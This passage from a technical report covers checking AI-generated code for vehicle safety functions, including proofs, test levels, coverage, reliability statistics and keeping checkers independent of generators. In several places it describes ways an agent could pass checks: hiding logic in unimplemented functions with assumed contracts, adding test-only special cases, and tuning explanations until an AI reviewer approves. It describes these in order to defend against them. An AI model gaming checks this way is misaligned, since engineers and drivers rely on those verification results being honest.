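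This protection does not cover functions whose code is missing, because Frama-C accepts their contracts without proof. An agent could therefore move a difficult calculation into a function that it declares but never writes, and give that function a convenient contract. The project should list every contract that Frama-C assumes and allow only those an engineer has approved. It should also lock the top-level contracts, as it locks the test files.

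A model can also usefully draft a top-level contract, provided a specialist checks it against the requirement before anyone generates code. The specialist should see the contract in plain words and as a table of inputs and results, because few wiper specialists can read ACSL.

### Is proof now cheap enough to be routine?

During 2026, AI agents wrote computer-checked proofs of major mathematical theorems. These proofs are far larger than any that a wiper function needs. The proof checker examines every step, so nobody has to trust the agents that wrote them. Agents will probably soon handle most proof obligations for small vehicle functions, including many that automatic provers now fail to prove. Amilon and colleagues still describe interactive proof, in which a person guides the proof assistant, as far from engineering practice. That assessment could soon be out of date if agents guide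 the proof assistant instead.

At Scania, the proof itself took little of the effort. Frama-C needed only seconds once the contracts existed. Writing the contracts and making sure that the handwritten code met them took about two person-weeks per module, including about a day for the interface contract. The steering-fluid module needed 271 lines of contracts for 88 lines of C.

The contract for a vehicle function gets less scrutiny than the statement of a famous theorem, which mathematicians have usually agreed on long before anyone proves it. The contract is new, and perhaps two or three people will ever read it. Amilon and colleagues had to study the handwritten code to resolve gaps in Scania's prose requirements. A team that asks a model to write a new function has no such code to consult. If handwritten code does exist, the team may copy its faults into the contract.

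For small sequential functions at ASIL C or D, proof already takes little enough effort to be expected wherever a sound contract exists. The case for expecting it is weaker for code with floating-point arithmetic or behaviour spread over several ECUs, where contracts and proofs are more complex than in these trials.

When proofs take less effort, engineers can also use them to check the specification itself before any code exists. For the wipers, an engineer could check whether the contract guarantees that the command follows the driver's request at motorway speed. The prover would show that it does not, with a counterexample in which the hood signal reads "open". This would reveal the problem of a failed hood switch without any coding or driving, but only if someone had thought to check the contract at motorway speed.

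## Testing the code in simulation and on hardware

The proof of the wiper function did not cover whether the scheduler calls the function on time, whether the hood signal is up to date, or whether the motor moves as commanded. Engineers have to test these points, and no single kind of test covers all three.

### From one function to a whole car

Teams usually run the cheapest tests first. A unit test calls one function with chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. In software-in-the-loop testing, the code runs on an ordinary computer, connected to a simulated vehicle, so each braking command changes the speed and distance that the code reads next. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the code runs on the real ECU, which exchanges electrical signals and CAN messages with a simulator in real time. Tests in a real vehicle come last, on a closed track and then on public roads.

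The braking rule that waits for five consecutive 10-millisecond cycles shows why one level of testing is not enough. The rule is meant to require five separate confirmations from radar and camera. Suppose the radar sends a report every 50 milliseconds, the camera takes 30 pictures a second, and the ECU's database keeps each value until a new one arrives. The function then reads the same radar report five times, so one false radar report and two misread pictures can trigger full braking.

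| Test level | What it adds | Does it find this fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Exact control of every input | No, if the tester simply supplies five "obstacle" values |
| Software-in-the-loop | Behaviour over time, with the car reacting to the code | No, if the simulator supplies a new report in every cycle |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The real processor, memory and message timing | Yes, if a tester sends one false radar report and two false camera reports |
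| Vehicle | Real sensors, brakes, tyres and people | Perhaps, as a rare braking event that nobody can explain |

Once engineers understand a fault found at a late test level, they should reproduce it in a test that needs fewer resources and can run after every change. Here that would be a software-in-the-loop test with realistic message intervals.

### Scenarios for adaptive cruise control

An engineer derives test scenarios by listing, for each hazard, the situations in which the function could cause it, then writing a numerical pass criterion for each situation. Each scenario in which the function must act needs a similar one in which it must not, because code that always brakes would pass all the collision tests.

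| Hazard | The function must act | The function must not act |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the car ahead | The car ahead slows from 100 to 60 km/h, so slow down | A car in the next lane slows down on a bend, so keep the speed |
| Braking without cause | A slower car cuts in 15 metres ahead, so brake | A faster car cuts in 15 metres ahead, so do not brake hard |
| Accelerating into an obstacle | The car ahead leaves the lane and the road is clear, so return to the set speed | The car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a stationary lorry, so do not accelerate |
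| Driving without sensor data | The radar stays silent, so warn the driver and hand back control | One radar message arrives late, so carry on |

Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h and the faster car in the second row at 120 km/h. The gap grows from 15 to 26 metres in two seconds without any braking. Code that uses only distance would brake hard anyway and could surprise the driver behind. The pass rule therefore needs a maximum level of braking in this scenario and a minimum in the paired one.

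Engineers can also write such rules about the order of events. *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026) checks a model of the code's behaviour against rules such as "brake only after a detection". One of its faulty examples brakes before detecting a pedestrian. Another waits for a detection by lidar, a laser distance sensor, in a car that has only a camera, so it would probably never brake for a pedestrian. This kind of check takes little effort, but it examines a model of the code, not the code's behaviour in traffic.

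Language models can also draft scenarios. Petrovic and Knoll report that GPT-4o turned written requirements for emergency braking into set-ups for the driving simulator CARLA. At least one of five attempts was fully correct for each two-car scenario, but none of ten attempts was fully correct for scenarios with a pedestrian, mainly because the model could not make the pedestrian and the car arrive at the same time.

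A timing error can make a test worthless without causing it to fail. For example, a pedestrian might start 4 metres from the car's path and walk at 1.4 metres per second while the car approaches at 50 km/h. The pedestrian has to start when the car is 40 metres away for the two to meet. If the script starts the pedestrian when the car is 60 metres away, the pedestrian will be across before it arrives, and code that never brakes will pass. Engineers can catch this error by running every "must act" scenario once with the function switched off and confirming that the cars collide or the pedestrian is hit.

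### What structural coverage measures

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have executed. The braking rule can be a single line of C with two conditions:

```c
brake = (radar_count >= 5) && (camera_count >= 5);
```

Any test that runs this line gives it full statement coverage. Decision coverage requires the whole rule to be true at least once and false at least once. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which ISO 26262 highly recommends at ASIL D, also requires tests showing that each condition can change the result on its own.

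| Test | Radar count | Camera count | Correct result | Result if the code says "or" instead of "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | Brake | Brake |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | Do not brake | Brake |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | Do not brake | Brake |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Do not brake | Do not brake |

Tests 1 and 4 reach full decision coverage, but they would give the same results whether the code used "and" or "or". Tests 1, 2 and 3 reach full MC/DC because the result changes between tests 1 and 2, where only the camera count differs, and between tests 1 and 3, where only the radar count differs. A rule with ten conditions typically needs about 11 tests for full MC/DC, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

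The choice of test values still matters. If 0 replaced 4, the three tests would reach the same coverage but miss a limit that the programmer had wrongly set to 3.

Full MC/DC also doesn't reveal that the function counts one radar report five times. The correct code would have another condition to check that each report is new. Coverage measures only the code that exists, so it can reach 100% without that condition. Someone has to compare the code with the requirement to find the omission, and if the requirement doesn't mention new reports either, they have to check the requirement against the hazard.

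Coverage is more useful for finding code that should not be there. If tests based on the requirements leave some lines unexecuted, either a test is missing or nobody asked for those lines. This is valuable with generated code because models sometimes add unrequested functions. The benefit disappears if a model reads the finished code and writes tests to execute every line.

### Time, memory and bad sensor data

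A function's worst-case execution time is the longest it can take on a particular processor for any permitted input. Suppose the cruise control code examines each object the radar is tracking, and takes 1 millisecond on a test drive with eight objects. With 64 objects, the most the radar can track, it would take about 8 milliseconds. If the other modules on the ECU need 3 milliseconds, the total exceeds the 10-millisecond cycle. This problem appears only in dense traffic, and the code is otherwise correct.

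The longest execution time that engineers measure may be shorter than the true worst case. Analysis tools can instead calculate an upper bound from the compiled program and a model of the processor. Kästner (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a mailing-list post from the toolmaker AbsInt, accepts that some processors allow no guaranteed bound. He advises choosing a predictable processor and proving the bound, which is possible even for complex single-core designs. A bound is impossible if the generated code contains a loop without a fixed limit or recursion of unknown depth.

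Memory faults can also stay hidden on a developer's computer. If generated code stores 200 past distances as 8-byte numbers inside a function, they take up 1,600 bytes of the stack, the memory for a function's temporary data. That fits on a desktop, where a program typically has megabytes of stack, but an ECU task with a 1,024-byte stack would overwrite other memory, perhaps another module's data. Engineers can add up the stack needed by the deepest chain of calls, then fill the real stack with a known pattern and check how much of it is unchanged after a long test.

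In fault injection, testers deliberately cut a wire, delay a message or replace a value. They can also freeze data, like the hood signal that stayed at "closed". Suppose the radar reports a gap of 40 metres and keeps repeating that value while the car closes in at 5 metres per second. The cars collide after eight seconds, with the function still reading 40 metres. A check for permitted values will not detect this, so the code needs a message counter or a time stamp, and the test has to freeze those as well.

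*Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch, 2026) gives a good example of a requirement for such tests. If the accelerator pedal signal becomes implausible, the engine controller must use the last plausible pedal position, and the engine speed must not exceed the demanded value by more than 10% for longer than 500 milliseconds. A tester can turn each number into a pass rule, but the measurements must be frequent enough to check the time limit. The recordings given to the language models in this study had one sample every half second, which is too infrequent to check a 500-millisecond limit reliably.

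These tests produce more data than people can read. According to Abboush and colleagues, one run can record hundreds of signals for several hours, and a campaign can include thousands of runs. In their study, a program used fixed rules to find the runs that broke a requirement, and small language models then tried to identify the injected fault. The best models were right 81.6% of the time. That is accurate enough to suggest where an engineer should look first, but fixed rules should still decide whether a run passes or fails.

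### Kirchner and Knoll's cruise control

Kirchner and Knoll ran unit tests and software-in-the-loop tests on generated code. Qwen2.5-Coder wrote an adaptive cruise control function in C++. The function received the position and distance of the car ahead and its own car's motion data, and returned throttle and brake commands.

In three independent runs, the model needed an average of 16.3 rounds to pass all the checks before the simulation. Unit tests accounted for eight of these rounds and the cppcheck rules for 4.3, while the structure and compilation checks took about two each. The three finished functions then each controlled a car in CARLA as it followed another car, whose behaviour was randomised so that the model could not fit its code to one scenario. A monitoring program used the simulator's true positions to evaluate the results. All three functions kept a distance of about 10 metres,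 mostly between 8 and 12, and none accelerated or braked harder than 5 metres per second squared.

Kirchner and Knoll conclude that their framework ensures compliance with safety-critical requirements, but they chose the checks behind this claim themselves. They took the minimum-distance rule from ISO 15622, the standard for adaptive cruise control, and added the 10-metre target and the acceleration limit. They report no assessment against ISO 26262, no injected sensor faults and no tests on an ECU. The code ran on a desktop computer with a 16-core processor, so its timing on vehicle hardware remains largely unknown. Kirchner and Knoll leave real-world tests to future work.

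The 10-metre target can also violate the ISO rule, which requires a distance of at least the minimum time gap multiplied by the speed. With a time gap of one second, 10 metres is enough only up to 36 km/h. At 100 km/h the car covers 10 metres in 0.36 seconds. If the car ahead then brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the function immediately brakes at 5, it needs 29 metres more than the car ahead to stop. The requirement lifts the braking limit in an emergency, but none of the three functions braked harder than 5 metres per second squared in the published runs. Those results show distance and acceleration but not speed, so a reader can't check whether the functions met the ISO rule.

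The trial shows that a small model from 2024 could produce working control code if a program kept sending its errors back to it. It is weak evidence that the code was safe, because the trial used one lead car in one simulator and left out most of the scenarios in the hazard table.

### Generated code on real vehicle hardware

Few published results come from real vehicle hardware, and the most relevant are from the same research group in Munich. In the 2025 hazard-light trial with CARIAD, Petrovic and colleagues ran generated C++ in a modified Volkswagen ID. Buzz on a test bench. The code ran on a zone controller, an ECU that manages one area of the car. The lights had to react to a detected person within 90 milliseconds, but the researchers checked that limit against time estimates in the design model and did not report a measured time.

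By October 2026 the group had moved on to braking. Petrovic and Knoll describe a test bench for software-in-the-loop and hardware-in-the-loop tests and state that they demonstrated emergency braking according to UN Regulation No. 152. They do not report stopping distances, impact speeds or the number of runs from the bench. They give more detail about the CARLA simulation, in which the car braked before a stationary obstacle. A language model had written the parts that calculate the time to collision and decide whether to brake, while a conventional generator produced the code connecting them. This division is sensible because testers can concentrate on the two parts most likely to be wrong.

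*Req2Road* ran generated tests on a production vehicle, but people had written the function under test, which detects a child left in a parked car and adjusts the cabin temperature. The same tests ran in simulation and, with different connection settings, in the car, which raised its cabin temperature from 18 to 22 °C as required. The researchers caution that a test can run without errors and still miss faults if its pass rule is weak or if nobody included cases in which the function must not act.

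Industrial use is ahead of published testing. Nine developers at the supplier AUMOVIO used the assistant described in *Generation and Verification* on active production projects for two weeks, but the study scored the generated code with pattern checkers and did not run it on ECUs. Carmakers may have much better unpublished evidence, but outside engineers can't use it, and the public record contains no failure rate for generated code on a vehicle ECU.

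### From the simulator to the road

The best recent comparison between simulation and hardware used small microcontroller boards. Zhao and colleagues found that their simulator and the physical boards gave the same verdict on 98.3% of a sample of generated programs. They had built the simulator's sensor models from datasheets and tested them with drivers that already worked on real devices. They still had to account for differences in start-up time. One chip reached the application code after 4 microseconds and another after about half a second, so a test timed from power-on would have sent the slower chip its first inputs before the program was running.

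Simulating a whole ECU is harder. *Toward Automated Virtual Electronic Control Unit (ECU) Twins for Shift-Left Automotive Software Testing* (2026) reports progress on making the simulated processor correct, but lists the ECU's many peripherals and its real-time constraints as future work. The simulation can therefore get the arrival time of a radar message wrong even if the simulated processor executes every instruction correctly.

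The simulator also has to represent the road. A car braking from 100 km/h needs about 44 metres to stop on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.9, and about 79 metres on a wet one with 0.5. Code that starts braking 60 metres from an obstacle would pass in a simulator that assumes dry asphalt, but the car would hit the obstacle on the wet road. Simulated sensors are also often too accurate, and may report exact distances unaffected by spray, dirt or reflections from a crash barrier.

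Engineers can measure how well simulation results match the real vehicle's behavior. They pick a sample of scenarios, predict the stopping distance or smallest gap in simulation, repeat the scenarios on a track, and compare the results with a tolerance set beforehand. They then vary the uncertain values in the simulator, such as friction and sensor delay, to see whether the code still passes. If it passes at a delay of 100 milliseconds and fails at 120, they need to know the real delay precisely or change the design.

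A failure in simulation is usually more informative than a pass. Engineers can examine the failure and decide whether it could happen on the road, but whether code that passes would also work on the road depends on everything the simulator leaves out.

### The statistical limit

If a function fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). After n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening. Solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

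| Hours without a failure | 95% upper bound on failures per hour | Time for 1,000 vehicles running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 12.5 days |
| 3 × 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 4 months |
| 3 × 10⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 years |
| 3 × 10⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 34 years |

A single failure during the test raises the last figure to 54 years.

The target of 10⁻⁸ per hour comes from ISO 26262, which uses it at ASIL D for random hardware failures, such as a chip wearing out, and sets no failure rate for software. As Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, software doesn't wear out, and its faults are present from the start. A fault causes failures at irregular times because the inputs that trigger it arrive irregularly, so a failure rate still makes sense for a given pattern of use. A carmaker doesn't have to demonstrate 10⁻⁸ by testing, and a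 few thousand hours of driving without a failure don't come close to demonstrating it.

The target for aircraft software is even stricter. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing for a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight would be expected to take more than a million years with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

Extrapolating from a record of tests and repairs does not avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli took one program whose failure rate had fallen steadily as programmers removed six faults. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows the same effect in data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the estimated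 mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, while total test time grew almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less.

The limit is less severe for functions that act rarely. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though not in every case. For emergency braking, about 3,000 representative emergencies without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the function misses fewer than one in 1,000. The rate of unwanted braking is harder to quantify because the function has 360,000 opportunities an hour to brake by mistake.

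Testers need to record whether each intervention was justified. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. An analyst has to use another simulation to reconstruct what would have happened if the vehicle had not braked.

Simulation could supply the 3 × 10⁸ hours of driving. If General Motors' hundred years of simulated driving a day means vehicles running nonstop, the company would reach that total in about 11 months. If a year means the roughly 300 hours that one person drives annually, it would take 27 years. The hours count as evidence only if the simulated traffic matches real traffic. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability in one environment does not predict its reliability in another.

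The program also has to stay the same, because test hours from before a repair were run on a different program. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make it. The only direct way to gain confidence in the fix is to run the new version for a long time. Salako and Muhammad cite statistical methods that carry over some evidence from an earlier version, but these require good grounds for believing that the change was an improvement. If a language model made the repair, the tests it has just passed are weak grounds for believing this.

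Each change to the braking code restarts the count of test hours, even for a large fleet of customer cars. A million cars driven for an hour a day collect 3 × 10⁸ hours in 300 days, with customers as the testers. If the carmaker changes the code every three months, each version collects only about 9 × 10⁷ hours. Even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is then 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

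## Keeping the checker independent of the generator

Tests, proofs and simulations compare the code with an expected result, which a person or a tool has to supply. If the model that wrote the code also supplies the expected result, the same mistake can appear in both, and the faulty code will pass.

### One mistake that passes five checks

Suppose a car's hood switch sends 1 for open and 0 for closed. An engineer asks a model for a wiper function but forgets to state these values, and the model assumes that 0 means open. The generated function turns the wipers off at 0 and passes on the driver's request at 1. The engineer then asks the same model for unit tests, a formal contract and a simulated hood switch.

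| Check | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | The code with expected results that treat 0 as open | Pass |
| Structural coverage | The lines in the code with the lines the tests execute | 100% |
| Mutation testing | The tests' results on the code and on faulty copies of it | Every faulty copy fails a test |
| Formal proof | The code with a contract that treats 0 as open | Proved |
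| Software-in-the-loop | The code with a simulated switch that sends 0 for open | Pass |

The five results show only that the model applied its assumption consistently. A single test that took the definition "1 = open" from the vehicle's signal list would have failed.

On a real car, somebody would soon notice this error because the wipers would not run with the hood closed. A mistake about a rarer value could stay hidden for years. For example, the switch might send 3 when it detects a fault in its own wiring, and the model might treat 3 as "closed". The wipers would work normally until the switch failed, and they could then run while somebody had a hand near the linkage.

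### What has to be independent

Independence can mean several things, and they protect against different problems.

| What is independent | What it protects against | Does it catch the hood error? |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Authors overlooking their own mistakes | Only if the second person looks up the signal |
| The organisation | Pressure from a manager who wants to release the product | Not by itself |
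| The model | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Only if the second model assumes something different |
| The reading of the requirements | One misunderstanding entering both code and tests | Yes, if the tester works from the signal list |
| Control over when a check runs | An agent skipping a check or running it on an old version | No, but it makes sure that a good test runs |

Testers who see the code before writing the expected results can lose their independent reading of the requirement. A tester who sees `if (hood == 0)` and then writes a test for that line is likely to copy the model's assumption. Testers should therefore write the expected results before seeing the code, and not take them from the model's summary of the requirement.

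### What ISO 26262 requires

ISO 26262 sets graded rules for who may carry out "confirmation measures", which judge whether a project has followed the standard and achieved functional safety. ISO (2018) covers these measures in Part 2, on safety management, while software development and testing belong to Part 6. 42HOW's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, a guide from a Chinese automotive publisher, explains the three measures:

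- A confirmation review checks a key document, such as the hazard analysis or safety case, against the standard.
- A functional safety audit checks whether the project followed the required processes.
- A functional safety assessment judges whether the safety measures are suitable and effective.

The standard grades the reviewer's independence in four levels.

| Level | Who carries out the measure |
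|---|---|
| I0 | The measure is advisable, and if the project carries it out, a different person should do so |
| I1 | A different person |
| I2 | Someone from a different team, with a different direct superior |
| I3 | Someone from a different department or organisation, independent in management, resources and release authority |

The required level of independence rises with the ASIL and also depends on the measure, so a project has to look up each measure in Part 2. According to 42HOW, planning for the assessment should start no later than system-level development, and the assessment has to be complete before release for production.

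Code verification is separate from the confirmation measures. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, lists the software safety requirements among the subjects of "verification reviews", and the assessment then uses the reports from those reviews. Independence levels I0 to I3 apply to the confirmation measures, not to unit tests. A project could therefore hire an assessor from another company while one model writes both the code and its tests. To expose this, the project should record the source of every expected test result and show the assessor that record.

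A disadvantage of independence is that reviewers know the design less well, according to slides from the Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation. An outside assessor may not know which value a particular hood switch sends.

### Twenty-seven programmers with the same blind spots

In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. Engineers once hoped that the teams would make unrelated mistakes. Some also hoped to simplify testing by running two versions on many inputs and assuming that the output was right whenever the versions agreed.

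In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After the programs passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran them on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

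The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. Based on their individual failure rates, two or more programs would be expected to fail on the same input about 126 times if their failures were independent. This happened 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight programs failed together.

The shared faults occurred at both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always at a computer's limited precision. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by considering only one of the two possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees. Most of Volvo's models made a similar mistake by omitting the case where two cars travel at the same speed.

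Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. They cautioned that their result came from one application and did not mean that N-version programming never works. The programs were 327 to 1,004 lines long, so the result applies more to single ECU modules than to whole vehicle systems.

### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

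Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as one, but language models have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to five agent systems, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests.

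| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 by students | 48 by coding agents |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more should fail by chance | 126 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |

The most common fault was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the one through all three has a radius of 13.

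Changing the agent system often didn't prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. In 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of these pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 of the million inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on fewer than one input on average. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so using any one of them would have worked better than voting. But without a trusted reference program, an engineer would not have known to choose one of those.

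*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) examines programs that 12 models, many of them small or old, wrote for 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five programs from a mix of models achieved 44% of the improvement it would have brought if their failures had been independent, compared with 24% for five programs from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, and vehicle functions tend to need an independent check most in edge cases.

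### How much a second model adds

Checking with a second model from another developer adds some independence, but the amount varies widely. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports results for four pairs of models on hard science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer between 2.1% and 46.5% of the time, depending on the pair.

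Developers' names are a poor guide to where a pair of models falls in that range. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model from Google and one from the company Writer that have no publicly known connection but chose the same answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more errors in that study, whereas Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' programs failed in more distinct ways. The tasks may explain the difference, since a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers and a program can fail in many ways. A carmaker should measure how often two models make the same errors on its own work, for example by having both check old faulty functions and counting the faults that both miss.

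Even a very different model cannot supply a fact that nobody gave it. If two models each guess at random whether 0 means open, both will be wrong a quarter of the time. If both follow the more common convention, they will always agree, and both will be wrong about any car that uses the opposite one.

A second model is more useful for raising objections than for voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the models was right. A vote discards a correct answer from the minority, but an engineer who investigates every disagreement can still find it, although many disagreements will be false alarms.

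For an ASIL C or D function, a project should count a second model as an extra check, not as independent verification, because the two models may share the assumption the check is meant to test.

### A verification tool that developers control

In October 2026, *Generation and Verification* described a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services and the supplier AUMOVIO. The assistant keeps its verify tool separate from generation and editing, so that developers can choose when to run it. The tool compares the code with AUMOVIO's own rules.

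The researchers collected more than 6,000 functions from AUMOVIO's production code, along with their requirements and any diagrams of their intended behaviour. They held back 822 of these functions, 574 in C and 248 in C++, and had the models write them again. Some models worked from the prompt alone, while others had also been trained on AUMOVIO's code. Automatic pattern checkers then counted the rule violations in each function.

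| Code | C, coding rules | C, architecture rules | C++, coding rules | C++, architecture rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, prompt only | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 32B, further training | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 32B, further training without near-duplicates | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompt only | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| Amazon Nova Pro, prompt only | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
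| AUMOVIO's production code | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

All the generated C code scored better than the production code, but the researchers do not conclude that it was better code. The checkers give higher scores to code with visible guards, such as a test that a pointer is valid before the function uses it. An engineer may leave out that guard because the calling function already guarantees a valid pointer, but the checkers examine only local patterns and count its absence as a violation. Unnecessary guards also take up memory and make timing harder to analyse.

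The models had another advantage in the comparison because their prompts contained the rules that the checkers used for scoring. The comparison therefore measured how well the models followed rules they had been given. The researchers did not check whether the functions met their requirements, and they report no compilation or unit-test results.

An example in the paper shows what such a checker can miss. An ASIL D function must check that the engine speed is between 800 and 6,000 rpm and that the coolant is no hotter than 110 °C. The code has the right guards, but it returns as soon as it finds an out-of-range speed. At 6,100 rpm and 120 °C, it reports the speed and never checks the temperature. The diagram supplied with the task prescribes this order, but the written requirement has no exception that allows skipping the temperature check. Someone has to compare the two documents to notice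 the conflict.

In a survey after their two-week trial, the nine AUMOVIO developers rated their experience 3.89 out of 5 on average and the gain in productivity 4.67 out of 7. Four used the assistant daily and four rarely. Six of the eight who stated a preference chose the version without further training, which also answered faster. Verify was narrowly the most-used tool, with four selections to three for each of the others. Some developers also ran it on code they had written themselves. Five of the nine said that the generated code followed the rules most of the time, and one said it always did.

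The developers were volunteers, and the researchers did not record how often the developers used each tool or how much generated code they kept. The pilot is therefore reasonable evidence that developers will use a separate verification tool, but not that the tool makes the code safer. The tool gives developers control over the check, but the generator and the checker still share the same rules.

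### AI as a reviewer

Nvidia is introducing AI to review work before using it to write. *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) describes a tool that reviews the software requirements for DriveOS, the company's operating system for vehicles. They argue that people can't check everything by hand, because thousands of documents and other items create tens of millions of pairs to compare. The tool reports possible defects but cannot edit the requirements, and an engineer decides what to do about each report.

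They expect the tool to need no qualification because later steps should catch its errors, and they state that its output must never be the only evidence that the requirements are adequate. This argument works only if engineers also review the requirements that the tool did not flag. If engineers read only the flagged ones, a defect that the tool misses may go undetected.

Di Miscio and Saracino tune the tool to miss as few defects as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requirements are defective. A tool that finds 90% of the defects and wrongly flags 10% of the sound requirements produces 18 correct reports and 98 false alarms, and misses two defects. If tired engineers then dismiss a third of the correct reports, eight defects remain instead of two. Nvidia lists voting between models as one way to reduce false alarms, but a vote can also remove a correct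 warning that only one model produced.

The generating model's explanation can also influence an AI reviewer. *Generation and Verification* cites experiments by Mitropoulos and colleagues in which the description of a code change systematically affected automated security reviews. An attacker who repeatedly rewrote the description using a copy of the review system succeeded in every case. A repair loop that revises its code and explanation until an AI reviewer approves could produce the same effect without an attacker. The reviewer should therefore receive the requirement and the code, but not the explanation.

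### Human reviewers and their workload

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a tool's result without checking it properly. Di Miscio and Saracino list it among the risks of AI reviewers but give no measurements. AUMOVIO's developers did not seem to trust the generated code blindly, but two weeks may be too short for complacency to develop. *Generation and Verification* also cites a 2026 study by Heander and colleagues, who worked with practitioners and found that the main difficulty in reviewing multi-file changes made by agents is deciding how much to trust them.

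The amount of generated code makes independent review harder. If a reviewer can carefully read 200 lines an hour and an agent produces 2,000 lines a day, each day's code takes ten hours to review. Either the queue grows or the reviewer starts to skim. A project can avoid this by accepting only as much generated code each day as its reviewers can read carefully.

A team can also measure its reviewers' attention by planting known faults in code it will not release. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20, the measured detection rate is 60%, but with so few faults the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. The planted faults should include wrong signal values and missing cases as well as coding errors.

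### Should engineers still read the code?

In July 2026, Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming book *Clean Code*, suggested a different way to handle the workload. Martin wrote that he no longer read any of the code his agents produced, because he would lose the productivity gain if he did. Instead, he relied on unit tests, quality metrics, mutation testing and other constraints on the agents. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) reports that he has since partly withdrawn this view.

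Seemann, also a programmer, accepts much of the argument. Code review has always missed some faults, and an automated process only has to do better than people. Seemann sees no inherent barrier to a process in which nobody reads the code, but points out that somebody still has to approve the release. If the software injures someone, a court can hold whoever approved it responsible, but it can't punish a language model.

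How well constraints catch errors in a vehicle function depends heavily on who writes them. Tests written by a specialist from the vehicle's signal list would catch the hood error even if nobody read the code, but if the agents wrote the tests, code with that error could satisfy every constraint on Martin's list. A formal contract has the same weakness if the generating model writes it.

A reviewer who reads the code can also find things that tests may miss, such as an unrequested function or a special case that exists only to pass a test. Small vehicle functions take little time to read. A reviewer could carefully read the 88 lines of Scania's steering-fluid module in under an hour. For safety-critical functions, skipping this review saves too little time to justify losing a check that can find different faults. Martin's argument is stronger for simulators, test scripts and other large programs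 that don't run in the car.

### Arrangements for a small team and a large supplier

The times below are rough planning estimates for a small function such as the wiper controller, except the time for contracts, which comes from Scania's experience.

| Task | Small team | Large supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Expected results | One engineer writes them from the signal list before the model starts (half a day) | A test team with its own manager writes them (one day, including questions to the developers) |
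| Running the checks | A locked server tests the final version (two days to set up, then almost no work) | A central group maintains the server and the tests (one or two permanent staff) |
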